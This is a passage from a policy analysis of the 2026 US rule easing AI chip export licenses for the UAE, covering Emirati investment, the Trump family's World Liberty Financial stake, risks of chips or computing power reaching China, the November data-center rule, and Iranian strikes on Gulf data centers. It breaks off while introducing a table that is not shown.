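The UAE made a second promise, tied more closely to chips, to support data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That promise seems to have affected the licenses of autumn 2025, which a US official said came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount.

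Emirati officials were also discussing investment in Washington about five weeks before the rule. In early June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, met Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department changed the rule. They met to strengthen economic ties and advance the AI partnership, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026).

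Investment is a good explanation for why the United States wanted to sell chips to the UAE, but it doesn't explain well why BIS stopped requiring licenses. As long as each shipment needed a license, officials could hold back the next one until the UAE had paid for its share of American data centers. The rule in the Federal Register does not make investment a condition of staying on Supplement No. 8. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027, which preserves some leverage, but officials who cared mainly about the investment would have had good reason to keep the license requirement.

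### Revenue for chip and cloud companies

Five senior Senate Democrats valued G42's 35,000 chips at over $1 billion in a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That is at least $28,500 per chip. At that price, the 500,000 chips a year in the draft deal of May 2025 would cost more than $14 billion a year, and the chips to fill the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $50 billion.

Nvidia would receive much of this money, but it might gain less than these figures suggest. If chips are as scarce as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says, Nvidia could sell many of the same chips to other customers. American cloud companies, which were to get four-fifths of the chips in the draft deal, would earn money by renting out the computing power. But several already had licenses for the UAE, so the rule mainly saves them the wait for new ones.

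### How much the UAE has spent

Ambassador Al Otaiba wrote to a business council on October 19 that the $1.4 trillion plan was ahead of its first-year targets, which he did not disclose. He put Emirati "spending and investment" in the United States in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the projects he listed did not show how he had reached that total, EconoTimes reported. One was Equatys, a satellite company that the Emirati firm Space42 and the American firm Viasat agreed in September to set up. Together they could contribute up to $1 billion, but only after forming the company and meeting the closing conditions.

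BIS used a different figure in the rule, describing the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". The UAE cited the same round number at an investment forum in New York in November, according to *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This appears to be the value of what Emirati investors already own in the United States, so it does not show how much of the pledge the UAE has carried out. Nobody outside the two governments can tell how much has gone into matching data centers.

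The war may have made the pledge harder to keep. Al Otaiba acknowledged that the fighting and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had strained the UAE's economy, but wrote that its investment plans were continuing. Washington may have eased access to chips partly so that the UAE would keep investing.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched the crypto company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a real estate developer, and Witkoff's sons. After winning the election, Trump chose Witkoff as his envoy to the Middle East. Witkoff then went to a crypto conference in the UAE and met Sheikh Tahnoon, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. About a week after the trip, two entities called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

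On January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The president's son Eric Trump signed the agreement, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. The Wall Street Journal made the deal public a year later, on January 31, 2026. Accounts of the purchase first relied on anonymous sources, but financial disclosures have since confirmed it, according to *Trump Humiliated in Bombshell Crypto Lawsuit* (Esposito, 2026).

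Aryam paid half the price, $250 million, up front. TribLive, citing the Journal, reported that $187 million of this went to Trump family entities, at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs, and another $31 million to an entity tied to two other co-founders. The president personally owns 70% of one of the Trump entities, according to a February letter from the House Oversight Democrats (2026).

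On the day of the chip rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren gave a higher figure, saying that Trump had made $263 million related to the deal, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She did not explain the number, but it is probably the president's personal share of the full price. If World Liberty's owners divided the second half of the price like the first, the Trump entities received about $374 million, and his 70% share of that is about $262 million.

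The deal also connected World Liberty directly to G42, which was asking the US government for chips at the time. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump, the president's son, and Zach Witkoff, the son of the president's envoy. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while continuing to work at G42.

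### MGX's payment to Binance

Sheikh Tahnoon's investment company MGX announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large crypto exchange, within weeks of Trump taking office. World Liberty then announced USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. In May 2025 World Liberty revealed that MGX would pay Binance in USD1.

The $2 billion went to Binance, but the Trump family could still profit from it. The issuer of a stablecoin takes in a dollar for each token, usually puts the money into safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. World Liberty could therefore earn interest on the $2 billion for as long as Binance held the tokens. Binance still had more than $2 billion of them in July 2025. At 4% interest, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate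 that the Senate Banking Democrats cited.

The same Democrats wrote that the transaction raised World Liberty's market capitalization from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. Those figures must refer to its stablecoin, as their colleagues correctly wrote in a letter of June 23. A stablecoin's market capitalization is the total value of the tokens in circulation, which World Liberty has to be able to redeem, so the company did not become $2 billion more valuable.

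### What the White House and the companies answered

A World Liberty spokesman told the Journal that the company took the investment to keep growing, and that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the White House's response that the president's "assets are in a trust managed by his children" and that "There are no conflicts of interest". When reporters asked Trump about the investment, he answered, "My sons are handling that, my family is handling it", and added that he had enough to handle with Iran, Russia and Ukraine.

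US and Emirati officials also told the Journal that the investments had not influenced policy, according to *US lawmakers question Trump's UAE AI chip policy change* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. World Liberty said in October that it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The company and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest in late November, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

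The White House's argument about the trust is weak. If the president's children manage a business and he receives much of the profit, he still has a financial interest in keeping its investors happy. Trump may not have known about the sale in January 2025, but he knew by the time reporters asked about it, months before the chip rule. The officials' denial that the money influenced policy is much harder to judge, because they could be right even though the conflict of interest is real.

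### The congressional inquiries

Democrats had begun asking about the stake before the war. On February 11, 2026, a group of House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether financial interests had influenced chip licenses for the UAE. Representative Ro Khanna started his own inquiry, according to Bankless' *Rep. Khanna Probes $500M UAE Investment in Trump Crypto Firm*. On February 13, senators wrote about the stake's national security risks to Bessent, who chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

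Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and needed Republican help to hold hearings. In their June letter, Warren and four other senior Democrats asked five Republican chairmen for hearings. On July 10 Warren demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify before the Senate Banking Committee about what she called a "corrupt deal".

Kessler did face questions four days later, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his agency's budget (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. Kessler testified that he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

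RT reported that Representative Bill Keating asked Kessler whether he had discussed the controls with Witkoff, and that Kessler declined to comment. Keating wanted an answer because Witkoff had co-founded World Liberty. Kessler's refusal proves little, since Witkoff was also the president's envoy to the region, and Kessler could have had ordinary government reasons to speak with him and to keep any conversation private.

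Warren wrote to Lutnick on August 5, mostly about the security analysis behind the rule. She also asked whether BIS planned to put other countries that belong to none of the export control groups into A:5. On August 19, Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick and asked him the question that Kessler had not answered. They also asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's upgrade and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had approved it (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They requested answers by September 2. Lutnick is not known to have replied publicly to either letter.

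Kamlager-Dove may be able to press these questions harder later. The February letter began an investigation that she plans to lead as a subcommittee chair once Democrats have a House majority, according to her office.

A lawsuit could also bring out more evidence. On October 22 Joel Greenberg, a shareholder in World Liberty's competitor Circle, sued Trump, Witkoff and World Liberty in federal court in Washington. He accuses Trump of violating the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. Since the clause concerns the payment itself, Greenberg could win without showing that the UAE got chips in return.

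### Where the critics got the rule wrong

The countries under US arms embargoes are in D:5. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks mistakenly wrote that countries in D:3 and D:4 are subject to these embargoes. The United States was selling the UAE billions of dollars' worth of weapons while the UAE was still in D:3 and D:4.

In her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren described G42 as having license-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". G42's approval covers only advanced computing items, which include chips, servers and some related software. BIS did not approve G42 for STA. Warren also wrote that STA lets companies export without end-use documentation, but most recipients have to sign a statement accepting its conditions. Her July 10 statement was more accurate because it distinguished G42's license-free access from the "favorable treatment" that BIS had promised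 MGX.

The House Democrats made a more important mistake in February, when they wrote that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips in May 2025, including 100,000 for G42. That number came from unnamed sources describing a draft. The first approval for G42 that the government announced came in November 2025 and was for up to 35,000 chips. The mistake makes the chips seem to have followed the crypto deals much faster than they did.

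The Senate Banking Democrats listed ten "policy actions" that benefited the UAE after the investment. The list includes some striking cases, such as Trump's pardon of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. But it also includes the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, which affected many countries, and G42's own announcement of its security framework, so the total is a poor measure of how many favors the UAE received.

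These mistakes make the letters an unreliable source on what the UAE received in July, but they do not affect the basic facts about the stake.

### What the dates can show

The table lists the main deals, chip decisions and events of the war in order.

| Date | Type | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Private deal | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| March 2025 | Investment | The UAE pledges $1.4 trillion |
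| March 2025 | Private deal | MGX announces its $2 billion Binance investment |
| Early May 2025 | Private deal | World Liberty reveals that MGX will pay in USD1 |
| May 15, 2025 | Chips and investment | Trump and the UAE's president unveil the AI campus and partnership |
| September–October 2025 | Chips | BIS licenses exports to US companies in the UAE |
| November 19, 2025 | Chips | The Commerce Department authorizes up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
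| January 31, 2026 | Private deal | The Journal reveals the World Liberty stake |
| February 28, 2026 | War | The United States and Israel attack Iran, which soon fires on the UAE |
| April 8, 2026 | War | First ceasefire |
| May 8, 2026 | Chips | The UAE announces its first batch of advanced chips |
| Early June 2026 | Investment | Al Mubarak meets Lutnick in Washington |
| July 10, 2026 | Chips | BIS exempts approved buyers from chip licenses and upgrades the UAE |

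The World Liberty deal came before all the Trump administration's decisions on chips for the UAE, so it could have influenced all of them, while the war could have influenced only those made after February 2026.

But the chip approvals count against the idea that Sheikh Tahnoon simply traded money for chips. Six months after the deal, the Commerce Department still did not plan to approve any chips for G42. When it approved some in November, it gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance, although there are no reports that Humain had bought a stake in World Liberty. This does not rule out a looser influence, in which the business relationship gave the Emiratis goodwill in the White House that they could draw on later.

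The timing of the July rule fits the war better, since the rule came a little over four months after the fighting began. But it also came soon after the June meetings on investment. These factors may also have worked together. Trump had profited from a deal with one of the Emirati officials who took their case to the White House, and the war gave those officials a much better argument.

McGuire went further, telling the Journal that there was "only one explanation" for the decision: "the UAE paid for it." He knows export controls well, but he was inferring the motive from how bad he thought the policy was. Governments adopt bad policies for many reasons, including gratitude to an ally and eagerness to sell their country's technology.

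The dates when officials asked for and drafted the rule would be better evidence. If they began work on the upgrade before February 28, the UAE's help in the war cannot have been the original reason for it. If the White House ordered it after the Emirati visits, over the objections of BIS's staff, the question would be which arguments the visitors used. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks requested the memoranda and agency recommendations that could settle this.

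## Whether chips or computing power could reach China

Chinese organizations could benefit from American chips in the UAE by obtaining the chips, renting computing power over the internet, or stealing the weights (the files that make up a trained model) of an AI model stored there. The July rule weakened US control over all three. It weakened control over renting most, because conditions in export licenses had been almost the only US restriction on it. In November BIS introduced a control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. It covers the UAE, although some press coverage suggested otherwise.

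### G42 and Huawei

G42 is publicly known to have invested in China and used Huawei equipment in the past, and it has since divested from China. In 2024, ThePrint reported growing concern in Washington that China might obtain American chips through the Middle East. G42, with its "historic ties to China", was a focus of that concern.

More seriously, press reports citing unnamed officials say that US intelligence in 2022 indicated that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China planned to exploit its relationship with G42. G42 denies passing technology to Huawei. The US government has not published the intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it was. Leber and colleagues mention only G42's "reported ties to Huawei", which they think may explain why the State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE.

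If the allegation is true, it describes G42 before the CIA assessed the company in 2023 and before Microsoft invested in 2024. G42 has since divested from China, so it has less to lose by refusing a Chinese request. But Sheikh Tahnoon chaired G42 then and still does.

The allegation also shows a limit of G42's security measures. Its controls on staff, buildings and computers guard mainly against outsiders and dishonest employees. They would be of little use if the company's own leaders decided to help Huawei. To detect that, the United States would need information that did not come from G42.

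### Smuggling or reselling the chips

Each license generally covered a fixed quantity, so inspectors who later found fewer servers than BIS had approved would know that some were missing.

Approved recipients can now buy any number of chips without BIS reviewing each order, and the July rule does not require them to report where the chips are. Supplement No. 8, as published in the Federal Register, has a column for addresses to help exporters identify the approved companies, but BIS left it blank for G42 and Core42. G42 and its suppliers will presumably keep records that BIS can ask to see, but BIS is less likely to know when it should ask.

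Diversion is still illegal, because an approved recipient needs a license to ship chips to China or sell them to an unlisted company in Dubai. The July rule mainly made the United States less likely to notice a breach.

BIS had already designed a way to drop individual licenses while keeping more oversight. In 2024 it let foreign data centers apply for "Validated End User" status, which would allow them to receive chips under a general authorization. A US official said the government would work with each applicant and its host government on security, ThePrint reported. The July rule has no comparable program.

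The UAE's record as a transshipment point gives some reason for concern. In September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 parties that BIS considered a threat to US national security or foreign policy interests, including two in the UAE, 23 in China and three in Turkey. Exporters generally cannot supply listed parties without a special license. The two UAE listings are a small share of the total, and they are not evidence about AI chips in particular.

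Iran's long use of Dubai to get around sanctions is more telling. Emirati authorities put serious pressure on Iranian networks there only after Iran began firing missiles at the UAE. This suggests that they can act against illicit trade, but that their willingness to do so depends on politics. They may be less willing to act against illicit trade with China, which has not attacked the UAE and is a valuable trading partner.

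BIS responds that its export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities against smuggling networks. An officer can visit a data center and count the servers, which is a fairly good check on physical diversion because AI servers are large and heavy, and a data center that lost thousands of chips would have obvious gaps. Most smuggled chips would therefore probably not come from G42's campus.

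A smuggler would be more likely to succeed by setting up a company that looked like an ordinary customer. US policymakers are scrutinizing Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The July rule did not make this method easier in the UAE, because an unknown company would still need a license or a place on Supplement No. 8.

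### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that its restriction on supplying advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies was still in force. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to supply advanced computing items to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever they operated. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule then moved the part of this restriction covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the older restriction had lapsed too.

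The guidance changed little in the UAE, where every buyer already needed a license because the country was still in Country Group D:4. But it confirmed that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in a friendly country.

Such a subsidiary would also be very unlikely to get a license. In January, BIS agreed to consider some exports to China itself case by case, for chips such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant met certain conditions. It kept a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, according to the Federal Register (2026). A Chinese company might therefore get H200s more easily in China than in the UAE. Because Chinese companies may be able to buy H200s legally, smugglers have most to gain from stronger chips, such as the Blackwells that G42 is buying.

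BIS did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the term or say how long these operators could keep using the chips.

The guidance also left open the simpler option of renting computing power from someone else's data center, which a Chinese company could do without owning any chips.

### Renting computing power

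If an engineer in Shanghai uses a server in Abu Dhabi, no chip crosses a border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Until November 2026, US export controls therefore did not bar data centers from renting computing power to customers in countries that could not freely buy the chips, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

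Licenses gave US officials a way around this. BIS had to approve each sale of chips to the UAE, so it could make approval conditional on whom the buyer would serve. Leber and colleagues wrote in July that these licenses had limited Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, and that the limits no longer applied. This was a strong criticism of the July rule, at least as it applied to new deliveries, but G42 may still have to observe the old conditions for chips it received under its earlier license.

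From July 10 to November 19, export controls did little to stop Core42 from renting newly delivered chips to an ordinary Chinese company. Some barriers remained, including controls on training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. G42 also had obvious reasons not to anger Washington so soon after getting the exemption. Leber and colleagues warned that Chinese companies might take advantage of the change, but did not report that any had done so.

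### The November rule on data centers

BIS released a new rule on November 16 that took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced computing items will go to a data center that will give a Chinese company direct or indirect access to a significant amount of computing power. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and also covers access by companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS wrote that such computing power could help to develop weapons, plan cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

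The owner or operator of a data center must also get a license if the data center starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, even if it had no such plans at the time. Data centers already doing this when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Any that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 200 to 330 of the newer Blackwell chips, depending on the model. The Blackwell figure is less than 1% of the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in 2025.

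Press accounts focused on a separate part of the rule, which requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. That part does not cover the UAE. The data center control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it applies to a data center in Abu Dhabi if the customer is headquartered in China. Johnson incorrectly described it as applying to data centers in countries under arms embargoes.

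Companies on Supplement No. 8 appear to have no exemption from the new control. BIS wrote in July that being listed on the Supplement "does not overcome" the license requirements in part 744 of the EAR, and it put the November control in that part, as section 744.24. BIS did not mention the Supplement in its summary of the November rule, so this conclusion comes from reading the two rules together. On this reading, G42, Core42, the UAE government and the eight American companies can receive chips without a license only if they do not plan to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

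The table shows how the control would apply to some arrangements in the UAE. It assumes that the data center's only Chinese customer is a carmaker, except in the last row, and that part 744 does not require a license for some other reason.

| Arrangement in the UAE | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| Core42 rents 500 H100s to the carmaker | No, because this is below the threshold |
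| Core42 rents 5,000 H100s to the carmaker | Yes |
| Microsoft's subsidiary rents 5,000 H100s to the carmaker | Yes |
| Core42 rents 500 H100s to the carmaker in each of two linked data centers | Yes, because BIS counts linked data centers together |
| Core42 rents 5,000 H100s to a French firm, knowing that it will resell access to the carmaker | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| Core42 runs product recommendations for a Chinese online store on 5,000 H100s | No, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems |

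### Ways around the November rule

A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at every one. This would not work well for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work better for running finished models or training several smaller ones.

The exemption for recommender systems creates a different problem. Online stores and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show people, and BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. But the same chips can train other kinds of models. To be sure a customer was using the exemption honestly, a data center would have to know what the customer was running as well as who the customer was.

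BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. An exporter that investigates honestly may still be deceived by a front company. BIS also depends heavily on the operator to notice a change in use and apply for a license. G42's proposed tracking system could help if it let US officials see which customers were using the chips, but in March G42 and its partners were still exploring it.

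The November rule requires a license and is not a ban, so Chinese companies may also get permission. BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy chips abroad. The difference makes some sense, since a data center can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but chips are hard to take back once sold.

The rule gives the Emirati government a reason to watch its data centers. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The UAE has more to lose from a lower status than most countries do.

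The legality of earlier rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster described some of BIS's assertions about earlier data center projects with Chinese customers as "contestable". Wiley thinks the new rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it entirely. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be among the main issues.

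### Chip buyers outside Supplement No. 8

The November rule may have created a gap for companies in the UAE that BIS has not approved. In July BIS had named the UAE in its license requirement for the less powerful controlled chips, but for the most powerful ones it relied on the worldwide requirement left over from the Diffusion Rule.

In November BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide requirement. It restored the older requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five new countries. The UAE is no longer in any of those groups.

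An unlisted company in Dubai therefore needs a license for the most powerful chips only if the rewritten regulations name the UAE or preserve the requirement in some other way. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions the UAE. If BIS did not preserve the requirement, the company would need a license for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. BIS almost certainly did not intend that, and an exporter would be unwise to ship the stronger chips without a license before checking.

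The UAE's absence from the list of five countries is also weak evidence that BIS considers it safe. BIS chose the five because it found an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in them. It may have left the UAE out because it judged the risk there to be lower, or because it had already made separate arrangements for the country in July.

In one respect, BIS now watches American companies more closely in the five countries than in the UAE. American companies can receive chips in Malaysia without a license only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In July, BIS set no such condition for the American companies on Supplement No. 8. It could apply the same requirements in the UAE without bringing back individual licenses.

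### Stealing a model's weights

A company serving an AI model to customers from a data center in Abu Dhabi usually has to store the model's weights there. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, which can cost far more than the servers that hold the files. The theft would also be hard to detect, because the original files would still be in place and the BIS officer would not discover it by counting servers.

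The Biden administration tried to control the weights directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Diffusion Rule, created an export control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers do not publish them. BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train such a model for a company from certain countries. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November it removed the model-weight category from its regulations.

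That control relied on license applications, so it would not have stopped theft. It would mainly have limited where American companies could put their most valuable models. In practice, protection in the UAE came from the companies' own security and from conditions the United States attached to chip sales, such as the security requirements in G42's 2025 authorization. BIS did not repeat those requirements in July, so it has less say over how approved recipients protect their data centers.

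Leber and colleagues argue that theft of model weights may become harder to prevent because the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and "freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf. They do not cite a case of stolen weights in the UAE. Their concern is reasonable, but hackers can also attack data centers in the United States, so the added risk depends on how much easier theft would be in Abu Dhabi.

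Security depends largely on who runs the data center. Microsoft can use much the same protections in the UAE as elsewhere. G42 hires its own staff, controls access to its buildings and has the country's national security adviser as its chairman. An American company that stored model weights with G42 would have to trust G42 as well as its own engineers. It would also have to consider whether the Emirati government might want a copy of the weights.

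G42's agreement with Microsoft commits it to American cybersecurity and physical security standards, and BIS did not cancel that agreement in July. A simpler safeguard is for AI developers to keep their most capable models out of data centers they do not trust. This does not depend on BIS, but a developer short of computing power may be tempted to use them anyway.

### Core42's reply and the Chinese alternative

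Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed some of the criticism in July. The company maintains that the UAE's new status will strengthen AI security, Combs reported. There is a case for this, because BIS exempted a short list of known buyers and kept license requirements for everyone else. That should concentrate the best chips in a few large data centers, which are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. But this only helps if someone outside G42 does the inspecting, and BIS did not provide for that in the July rule.

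Supporters of the sales also argue that if the United States refuses to sell, the Gulf will buy from China. G42 gave up Huawei partly to get American technology. If the United States had then withheld the chips, G42 would have had less reason to stay away from Huawei, and other governments might have decided that breaking with China was not worth the trouble.

Huawei, by contrast, was offering the UAE only a few thousand older chips in 2025. Emirati investors also have options outside the US and China. Leber and colleagues note that MGX recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral. They take this as a sign that Gulf investors want alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

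The argument about China supports selling chips much better than it supports ending the license requirement. The United States was already selling chips to G42 in 2025, with conditions attached. During months of slow licensing, G42 kept asking for more American chips and offered to let US officials track how it used them. This suggests that G42 was not about to switch to Huawei, and that Washington could have kept some of its conditions without losing the customer.

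## Data centers within range of Iranian missiles

The war strengthened the UAE's case for American chips, but it also made the country a more dangerous place to put them. On March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which sets reliability standards for data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

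### The attacks on Amazon

The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. AWS warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", or separate groups of data centers. A customer can keep copies of its data in several zones, so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop its service. The strikes badly impaired two of the UAE region's three zones, while the third kept running with some problems, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. In Bahrain the disruption spread to a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. Leber and colleagues overstated the outages when they wrote in July that Amazon's servers in both countries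 had been offline since early March.

The outage lasted more than six months. MongoDB's incident report, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), described the database company's services on AWS as significantly impaired in the UAE and not operational in Bahrain. On September 3 MongoDB added that the problem was continuing. On September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

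Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed another strike on July 21, after the ceasefire collapsed, saying it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported that CNBC could not verify the claim, although Leber and colleagues treated the strike as fact. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so even a successful attack would have interrupted little.

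Iranian state media said in March that the military had targeted an AWS site in Bahrain because the site supported US forces, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. If Iran does choose targets this way, each new American data center in the Gulf is another target. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes Gulf governments as asking whether their alignment with Washington had caused the threat instead of protecting them from it.

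### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a potential target. They showed a map of the supposed site and warned that "nothing stays hidden from our sight".

The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war, two anonymous sources told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, September 11, 2026). The UAE had apparently chosen this site for its most valuable AI project before the war began.

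Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some of the data centers underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They also planned to add missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some extra protection.

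G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under review. Both accounts could be true if the company meant only the first phase. But official reassurances about war damage in the UAE deserve some caution. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of drone strikes.

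Spreading out the campus would also weaken the argument that the July rule concentrates the best chips in a few places that are easy to inspect. More sites, some inside mountains and holding military data, would be much harder for a US export control officer to check.

### What war adds to the cost

Shipping is the most immediate problem. The fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which the UAE imports construction materials, and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries.

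Insurance has become more expensive and harder to get. The Indian news site Scroll.in reported that companies found standard commercial policies exclude acts of war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of separate war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover. The head of Constellation Energy, an American power company that supplies data centers and benefits when developers build in the United States, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out.

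Developers can protect a site with blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling, or build duplicates. Aleria, the Emirati AI company with a large Nvidia order, had considered a single data center. "Now we have to distribute it, especially for security reasons," its chief executive, Eric Leandri, said in May, according to Essaid. Duplicate sites work well for keeping hospital records or government services available, but are less useful for training a very large AI model, which needs a huge number of chips in close communication.

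The UAE depends on foreign workers, who can leave. Only about 15% of its AI workers were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and more than 90% in Israel, according to a workforce report cited by Leber and colleagues. Building data centers also requires grid engineers and experienced managers, and employers may have to offer them hazard pay.

### An economic model of building in wartime

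Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a colleague tried to estimate these costs. The first two later joined Leber in writing the July article that criticized the chip rule.

They modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries. For each country, they estimated twelve years of revenue, costs and taxes, added the value of the business after that, and discounted future money at about 6% a year. They averaged the results for waiting for a grid connection and for running gas turbines on site until the connection is ready. They valued a data center in the United States at about $10 billion.

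Speed mattered more than any other difference between countries. A new data center of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a six-month delay can postpone more than $1 billion in revenue. The owner still earns most of that money later and can usually put off buying the chips, so the modeled loss for a US site is smaller, at $353 million.

Before the war, the UAE ranked first because its modeled time from project approval to first operation was 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. The table shows how the result changed in two war scenarios.

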